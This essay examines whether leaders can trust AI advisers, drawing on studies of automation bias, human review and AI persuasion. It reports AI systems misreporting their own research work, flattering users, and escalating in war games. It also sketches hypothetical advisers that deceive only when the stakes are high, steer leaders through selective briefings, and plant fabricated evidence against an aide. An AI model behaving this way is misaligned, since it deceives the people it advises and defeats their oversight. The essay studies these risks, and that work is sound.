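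The models in the first CSIS study are also old, and results for one model may not apply to its successors. An earlier war-game study, summarised by Stanford HAI, found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear war. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. If training changes a model's behaviour that much, a defence ministry has to test the exact version it plans to use.

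### When an AI reports on its own work

A leader can't rely on an AI adviser to report its own track record accurately. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading AI systems 15 open scientific problems, and the systems produced 135 papers. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, according to Inc. Russia. The most common failure was describing work that the system had not done. Some papers gave figures that did not match the system's own logs, and in 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without saying so.

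OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the papers and also produced the highest number of clean ones, 11 out of 15, so it may have been lenient towards its own work. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact count is uncertain.

The systems' logs made it possible to catch some of these false claims. A minister who receives a confident report on a tax reform usually has no such record to check it against.

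### What a run of correct answers proves

Suppose that a good adviser is right 90% of the time and a poor one 65% of the time, and a leader has no idea which kind an AI is. After one correct answer, the probability that it is a good adviser is

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.65} \approx 58\%$$

One success has raised the leader's confidence in the adviser only from 50% to 58%. Success on an easy forecast, such as Grok's about Venezuela, should raise it even less. Ten correct answers in a row would raise it to about 96%, if the questions were hard enough to separate good advisers from poor ones.

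This calculation assumes that the leader picked the adviser before seeing its results. A poor adviser has a 1.3% chance of getting ten answers in a row right, but among 527 poor advisers we should expect about seven to do so. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. That may reflect great skill, but a market with many traders will produce some spectacular winners by luck. A leader who chooses the adviser with the best past results should test that adviser again on new questions.

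A longer record can put an upper limit on how often an adviser is wrong. If its true error rate is e, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is $(1 - e)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when e is about 1%. So after 300 correct answers in a row, a leader can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. For n correct answers in a row, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/n.

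Passing 300 checks without a failure would be an excellent record for most purposes, but it is weak evidence against rare deception. An adviser that misleads the leader at random once in 1,000 answers has a 74% chance of passing all 300 checks, since $0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$. The leader would need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. For each check, the leader also has to establish the correct answer independently, which is hardest on the questions where the leader most needs advice.

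Even 3,000 checks on routine matters would not expose an adviser that misleads only when the stakes are high. The 1% limit applies only to questions like those in the test, so it does not cover a decision about war, where the high stakes would trigger the deception. The leader could add test questions that look high-stakes, but they would work only if the adviser could not tell them from real ones. The Brier score also rewards honesty only on answers that are scored, so an adviser loses nothing by distorting an answer that nobody will ever check.

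### There is only one history

Carl Shulman explained in his 80,000 Hours interview why asking an AI about the past can provide thousands of separate checks on its judgement for some questions but not for others. An AI could forecast what will happen next year to each of a million workers, and the results would give a great many separate tests because one worker's fortunes are largely independent of another's. But forecasts of unemployment, house prices and bank failures in 2008 all depended heavily on a single event, the financial crisis. An adviser would look brilliant or hopeless on all of them depending on whether it foresaw that crisis.

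Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap reduces the evidence. If the errors on any two of n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand forecasts are worth about ten, and a million are worth no more than ten either. The 300 clean answers would also count as roughly ten, and ten clean answers limit the error rate only to about 26%.

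Forecasts of AI progress may show this effect. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. The forecasters may have made many separate mistakes, or a single mistake about the speed of AI that spoiled every forecast depending on it. Which explanation is right affects how far to trust the same forecasters on other subjects.

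Training a model on past events also leaks information about the answers to test questions. Suppose developers take a model whose training data ends in 2002 and train it to forecast the following decade. When training corrects its forecast about a recession in 2008, the model also learns something about unemployment and public health in the years that followed. If the developers then test it on those subjects, it will do well partly because its training included information about the outcomes.

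Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues finding that a model told to forget later events still behaves differently from one that never knew them. Shulman suggests taking a model trained only on old data, improving its general reasoning, and saving the large historical questions for a final test. That is sound, but if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, their choices will leak the answers back into it.

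Live contests such as ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, but they can only collect results as fast as events occur. A head of government who made five of the largest decisions each year would need 60 years to collect 300 results, even if someone could establish whether each piece of advice had been right. The developer would replace the AI many times in those years, and each new version might have a different error rate.

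## Do people follow AI advice too much or too little, and does human review catch its errors?

A head of government cannot wait 60 years for an adviser to build a track record, so the usual safeguard is to have a person review each piece of advice before anyone acts on it. That works only if reviewers accept good advice and reject bad advice. Experiments show that people make both kinds of mistake, and that a reviewer tends to make the results worse when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer.

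### Two opposite errors

The American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to an algorithm's despite good evidence for the algorithm.

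Automation bias can also lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems failed to tell friend from foe and three people died. One cause was an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated automation bias in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored their instruments less well than participants with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed wrong advice that their instruments contradicted (errors of commission). If staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, as officials later said, they made an error of omission. By contrast, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had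 watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had forecast better than a human.

### Cadets, civil servants and executives

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then switch their answer. The recommendation was wrong about half the time. After AI advice, people with almost no background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. So a little knowledge of AI seems to make people rely on it more, while a lot seems to make them rely on it less. But these were members of the public with at most ten seconds to recognise an aircraft, conditions very different from those of a cabinet decision.

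In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, the public switched to its wrong answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. The cadets switched to the AI's answer nearly twice as often when the instructions described it as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

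Kahn and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice was the more common error, at about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably too high. They counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, and their number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser. So the 45% seems to include trials in which people were already right and had no reason to switch.

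Civil servants may be more careful than the public. Researchers gave 1,345 of them a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and found no sign of automation bias. The 904 participants in an earlier experiment had followed such predictions more readily when the predictions matched group stereotypes, but the civil servants did not. A scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits had broken shortly before, which may have made them more cautious.

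In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. The peer group became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

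All the forecasts were about Nvidia, so ChatGPT's optimism might have seemed justified if the company's shares had done better. The rise in confidence is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how the shares performed. The article attributes this rise partly to ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers, which no sceptical colleague was there to challenge.

### Does power make leaders ignore advice?

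Powerful people tend to discount advice. In the experiments in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, participants who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as heavily as advice from novices. They were more confident in their own judgement and felt that they were competing with the adviser. When the experimenters made them feel cooperative instead, they gave the experts' advice more weight. Other research has found that people with more power also make less accurate final judgements.

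This may not carry over to advice from a machine. Board Agenda's *Why insecure leaders trust algorithms over advisers* (2019) describes three experiments in which Ingvild Müller Seljeseth had more than 500 business students answer questions as leaders would. Participants in insecure positions were reluctant to take other people's advice on how many peas were in a jar. The European's *Insecure leaders won't take advice* reports that when the question was about share prices, these participants accepted advice from an algorithm more readily than from a person. Seljeseth's explanation is that leaders don't see a machine as a rival.

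How students act when playing leaders is weak evidence of how presidents would act. But if Seljeseth is right, a leader who ignores the cabinet may still listen to a chatbot, and the people best able to spot the chatbot's mistakes will have the least influence.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

How often people follow AI advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measuring it requires knowing both how often a person accepts correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice.

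Suppose an official reviews 100 yes-or-no cases in which their own first answer differed from the AI's:

| | Official accepts the AI's answer | Official rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The official accepts 60 of the 80 correct answers (75%) and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%), so the final decision is right in 70 cases. That is far better than the 20 the official would have got right alone, but worse than the 80 from accepting every answer. The table leaves out cases where the official and the AI made the same mistake, which this kind of review cannot catch.

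AI advice can mislead experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer after seeing the AI's estimate. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the experts' errors larger.

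### When a human makes the AI's answers worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

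Humans with AI did much better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of these experiments, for example, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI's help. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

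Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. People working with AI did better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose among fixed options. Leaders mostly choose among options that others have prepared, which is the kind of task where results were worse.

Most of these experiments predate today's chatbots, but later trials with doctors found something similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether doctors got it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly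 beat the AI alone.

These experiments undermine the common assumption that adding a human makes a good AI safer. They don't show that a minister should hand over decisions to an AI. The researchers could score the results in all of them, which is often impossible for a leader's decisions. A society may also want a person in charge for reasons other than performance.

### The human who signs off

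Laws and official guidance often assume that human review will catch an algorithm's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, a rule an agency can get around by having someone approve whatever the machine produces. Fourteen stressed that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm. Seven required "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely.

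Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. American judges overruled algorithms more freely, but often to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green cites one counterexample, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

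Green argues that ineffective review can be worse than none because it creates a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a faulty system it would otherwise have rejected, then blame the official who signed off when something goes wrong.

Reviewers may also go along with AI advice they think is wrong because they expect to be penalised for rejecting it. A controlled experiment by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin found that workers are penalised for ignoring AI recommendations even when they know better, according to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*.

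Green would require agencies to show that their form of review works before they adopt an algorithm, and to get public approval for it. A ministry could test this by planting known errors in the advice and counting how many its reviewers catch. It should also count how much good advice they reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

### Why review weakens as the AI improves

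Suppose the AI is right in a share a of the cases where it and the reviewer disagree. The reviewer accepts a share c of its correct answers and rejects a share r of its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, review beats accepting everything only if

$$(1 - a)\,r > a\,(1 - c)$$

Human review does more good than harm when the errors the reviewer catches outnumber the correct answers they reject. If the AI is right in 80% of disputed cases, a reviewer who catches half its errors helps only if they reject less than 12.5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 99% of those cases, the limit is about 0.5%. A reviewer whose skill stays the same will go from helping to harming as the AI improves.

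Reviewers also check less as errors become rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that a perfectly rational worker, not only a lazy one, may abruptly stop checking after a small improvement in the AI. In a simplified example, suppose that catching an error is worth 50 hours of a reviewer's time, and an hour spent checking an answer catches 30% of errors. If the AI is wrong 7% of the time, checking an answer is worth 0.07 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.05 hours, slightly more than the hour it takes. The reviewer checks, and 4.9% of answers are still wrong after review. An upgrade then cuts the AI's error rate to 6%. Checking is now worth only 0.9 hours, so the reviewer stops,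 and the share of wrong answers rises to 6% even though the AI has improved.

The ministry may lose far more from an error than the reviewer does, in which case it would want the checking to continue. It could give the reviewer a stronger incentive to catch errors, although Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives can backfire.

### Changing how people receive the advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that making people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. This takes little effort and leaves a record of what the leader thought beforehand. But the cadets and the medical experts all answered first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Deciding first also does little for a leader who is too stubborn to change their mind.

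Another idea is for the AI to abstain from advising on some questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people making personal finance decisions. Among those who considered themselves experts, acceptance of the AI's later advice rose from 38% to 53% if it had earlier abstained on some questions. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

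All the advice in this experiment was sound, but accepting it did not always improve the decision. Each question had two equally good answers, and the AI recommended the other to anyone who had already picked one. Participants were told that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but it abstained on questions picked at random. Its abstentions carried no information, but they still made confident people more willing to follow its advice. A leader should therefore ask whether an adviser that sometimes declines to answer is more accurate when it does answer.

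People may also accept a good recommendation that rests on bad reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children, and let them choose among three AI advisers. The first shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The second recommended what they favoured, but for reasons they cared less about. The third matched them on both. The first was the most popular, with 40% of choices.

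So people asking for advice do not simply want agreement, at least on questions of value with no plainly correct answer. They were more guarded about giving the AI control, rejecting all three advisers in 38% of choices when the adviser would act on their behalf, compared with 12% when they would only consult it.

A leader who checks only an AI's conclusion would not notice if its reasons differed from their own. If an AI recommends keeping schools open because closures harm poor children, and the minister agrees because closures are unpopular, they will disagree once closures become popular.

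### What a reviewer can still catch

A weaker reviewer can catch mistakes that are much easier to check for than to avoid. Trusting the Tool cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. That is why an outsider could expose the invented references in Deloitte's report without being able to write a better one.

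An AI's explanations can do harm if they give people nothing to check. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to look up or could notice an inconsistency.

Lumbroso proposes that every important recommendation should come with the condition that would have changed it. An adviser that recommends closing the schools might add that it would keep them open if children rarely passed on the virus. An official can then change that assumption and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was not the one that mattered. If it changes, the official has learned that the advice depends on that fact and can ask an epidemiologist about it. The test does not show that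 the advice is good, and it may not expose an adviser that is deliberately steering the official.

Reviewers can also notice that the AI has answered the wrong question. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. Measuring how much to trust the AI about distances would not have helped, because the hiker needed to think about shelter or turning back.

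In many decisions that reach a leader, the goals are in dispute and nobody has listed all the options. Even a minister who could never beat the AI's forecast of how many deaths a lockdown would prevent can notice that its advice left out the children who would miss school, or compared only two policies when there was a third. The minister may also know about a promise to a coalition partner that appears in no document the AI has read. A superhuman AI might eventually spot omissions better than ministers too, but only the minister can say which of the government's aims should take priority.

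## Can an AI adviser steer the leader it advises?

The reviewers in those experiments mostly faced accidental mistakes, which are easier to catch than deliberate steering. AI systems already change people's minds more effectively than expert human persuaders do, although most of the effect fades within months. An adviser that also writes a leader's summaries and lists the options would not need to win an argument, so it could have more influence than the persuasion experiments measured.

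### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

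Presenting facts worked better than any other technique the researchers tried. Two well-known methods, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their personal experiences, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information.

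Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. Checking an adviser's facts would protect a leader from errors, but an adviser that said only true things might be about as persuasive.

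Making a model more persuasive also takes few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would change a person's mind most, and used that reply each time. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

### AI against champion debaters

In 2025 it was still unclear whether AI was more persuasive than humans. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbot conversations with 30- to 60-second campaign videos among 5,267 participants and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

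*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the humans a much better chance. Its 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other human persuaders included professional canvassers from a fundraising company. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were chatting to a human or an AI.

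| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. The AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies, which averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

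A leader could therefore weaken an adviser's influence by asking for short answers, though the slower AI was still as persuasive as a champion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

### Persistence, and the step from opinion to action

Most of the effect wears off. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. When 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the same statements again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

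The fading of the persuasive effect matters less when someone acts soon after the conversation. A president who orders an air strike that evening cannot undo it after the effect fades. Leaders may also talk to the same adviser every day, and these experiments did not establish whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested 14,779 people and found that AI could get them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But they found no correlation between the AI's effects on people's opinions and its effects on their behaviour. In a comparison with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with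 a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. We can't infer from either figure how likely an AI is to get a minister to sign a treaty.

Almost everyone in these studies was a member of the public, recruited online, with little at stake. None of the experiments tested ministers, generals or senior officials, who may be harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. People also seem to change their views less on questions they have already settled. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes, though this was still roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement.

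Expertise does not fully protect people from being swayed by AI advice, however. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price and the doctors who assessed tumour samples both replaced good answers with worse ones after seeing AI advice, even though no one had set up the AI to persuade them.

### Telling leaders what they want to hear

An adviser may also tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a simple way to measure it. Researchers ask a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X", and count how often the model switches to the wrong answer. The paper found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, which is a problem for companies that want their chatbots to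 sound friendly.

Apparent authority can make the problem worse. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, researchers asked chatbots to diagnose problems of the mouth and jaw. Gemini was right 65% of the time when the question was neutral, 53% with a misleading cue and 32.5% with an authoritative cue. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also did worst with the authoritative cue. A prime minister who starts a question with "My view is" may give the chatbot a strong cue without meaning to.

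Something similar may explain the reversal in AlgorithmWatch's test with the two politicians. The test used two emails about regulating AI, one from a centre-left office that said it supported strong rules and one from a centre-right office that said it worried about sweeping ones. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported, and the chatbot gave each its own position back with "medium" confidence. The emails differed in the views they expressed as well as in the names, so the chatbot may have been following the views.

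It is less clear how much sycophancy distorts decisions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced they had been right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who got a version that didn't flatter them. They also trusted the sycophantic version more.

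Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who used it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who decided alone. They also became more accurate on questions with right answers. Of 249 researchers who had made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings.

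These findings can both be true because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with none at all. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the useful information in the chatbot's answers apparently outweighed the flattery, and the benefit shrank when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic. So a leader with nobody to ask may be better off with a somewhat sycophantic adviser than with none. But most leaders have civil servants, and a leader who stops listening to a candid official because the chatbot is more agreeable could easily end up worse off.

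The studies also differ on whether people want to be flattered. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic version less than the ordinary one, which was already flattering. Perhaps companies already make their chatbots as flattering as most users like.

### Choosing what the leader sees

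An adviser can steer a leader without being eloquent if it controls the information that reaches the leader. Suppose 20 studies have measured whether closing schools slows an epidemic, and eight found that it does. A minister asks for a one-page summary, which has room for six studies. The adviser picks all six from the eight that found an effect and describes each accurately. An official who looks up all six will find no errors, but the minister will still have a false picture of the evidence. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

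The adviser can also influence a decision through the list of options. Imagine three ministers who must choose between a tax cut, a railway and paying off debt, with these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Tax cut | Railway | Debt |
| Minister 2 | Railway | Debt | Tax cut |
| Minister 3 | Debt | Tax cut | Railway |

If the briefing includes only two of the three options, the tax cut beats the railway by two votes to one, the railway beats debt, and debt beats the tax cut. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of circular majority in the eighteenth century. Whoever drops an option from the briefing therefore decides the result without changing anybody's mind. The omission would be hard to call suspicious, because a short briefing has to leave something out.

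A leader who senses that something is missing from an AI adviser's recommendation may ask it for the best case against that recommendation. If the adviser supplies a weak case, the leader will easily refute it and become more confident in the recommendation. Asking for counterarguments helps only if the adviser or someone else supplies good ones.

An AI can also filter information badly without any aim of its own. In another of its small tests, AlgorithmWatch asked a language model to rate an argument for nuclear power. The model gave it 0.78 out of 1 when told it came from an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when told it came from the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead take the argument more seriously if it had convinced a natural opponent. An adviser that used such ratings to choose what went into a minister's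 briefing could leave out an opponent's change of mind, which the minister would most want to know about.

These choices are even harder to notice when many people rely on the same AI. If three officials put similar questions to the same chatbot, the minister may hear the same opinion from all three and mistake it for agreement among experts. The officials would be like the followers of Goldman's guru, except that they might not realise they were all relying on the same source.

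### A minister who knows the adviser's rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, showed that an adviser can steer a leader even if the leader knows how the adviser is biased and allows for it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and has to report the result truthfully to a judge. The same reasoning applies to a minister taking advice.

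Suppose 30 out of every 100 projects are good, and the minister approves a project only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without advice, the minister would reject them all. The adviser can tell which projects are good, but it aims to get as many approved as possible. If it endorsed every project, its endorsement would carry no information and the minister would still reject them all. If it endorsed only the good projects, it would get 30 approvals.

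It can do better by endorsing all 30 good projects and three in seven of the 70 bad ones, which makes another 30. The probability that an endorsed project is good is then

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 50\%$$

This just meets the minister's standard, so the minister approves 60 of the 100 projects. The minister knows the adviser's rule and applies it correctly, but still approves twice as many projects as an honest adviser would have recommended.

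The minister gains nothing from the advice, and all the benefit of the adviser's knowledge goes to the adviser's own purpose. With the advice, the minister makes 70 of the 100 decisions correctly, approving 30 good projects and rejecting 40 bad ones. Rejecting every project without any advice would also have been correct 70 times.

An AI adviser can steer a leader without lying. It can choose a test that every good project passes and three in seven bad ones also pass, then report the results accurately. Checking its calibration would not expose this. If it gave every project that passed a 50% chance of being good and every other project a 0% chance, its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.15, which is better than the 0.21 it would get by always forecasting 30%, the overall share of good projects.

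The minister can defend against this by demanding stronger evidence. If a share g of projects is good and the minister approves only those with at least a probability t of being good, the adviser can get at most g/t of all projects approved. When 30 of 100 projects are good, raising the standard from 50% to 75% cuts approvals from 60 to 40. Only 10 of those are bad, so 90 of the 100 decisions are now correct. This works only if the adviser believes the minister will stick to the higher standard, even when tempted by a project that is 60% likely to be good.

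Real leaders seldom know, as this minister does, how many projects are good or what rule the adviser follows. But unlike the minister, they can usually get some information elsewhere.

### Warnings and labels

Telling people that an adviser is an AI seems to give them little protection. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave people the same message about a policy and told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author.

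Warning people that an AI is biased can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's effect on their beliefs by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

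In this experiment the AI was correcting a misconception, so people who heeded the warning became less accurate. A leader can't learn from a general warning which answers to discount or by how much. A leader who discounts every answer equally will lose good advice along with the bad.

### Trust earned by good advice

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether steering could lead to disaster or would resemble problems that governments already survive. The more worried imagine a busy politician whose AI has been right for years. When the politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Then the AI reports that a longtime human aide is secretly working against the politician. A think tank's report and many messages from voters seem to confirm that the aide's advice has been bad, but AI produced the report and many of the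 messages. When the politician asks for evidence in the aide's favour, the AI presents only the weakest.

The AI in this story can steer the politician without claiming anything absurd. Many of its earlier claims were surprising and turned out to be true, so the politician has no special reason to doubt this one. The politician would have to be on guard all the time, because the AI needs to succeed only occasionally.

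A simple calculation shows how much the politician should discount such a claim. Suppose that 2% of aides are disloyal, and that an honest AI accuses 99% of the disloyal ones and only 0.1% of the loyal ones. If this AI accuses an aide, the aide is about 95% likely to be disloyal. If there is also a 1% chance that the AI is steering the politician and would accuse this aide whether or not the aide is loyal, that probability drops to about 65%. Even a small doubt about the AI's aims should matter a lot when the accusation is unusual, and years of accurate advice on roads and budgets may do little to remove that doubt.

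Sceptics reply that democracies have survived biased human advisers. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political leanings, and politicians trust some of them too much and others too little. The sceptics also doubt that AI companies would let their systems answer the most important questions without constraints. They would expect much worse results from AI advice only if leaders could no longer understand the issues, even with help from rival advisers, and the simple, obvious course of action had become catastrophic.

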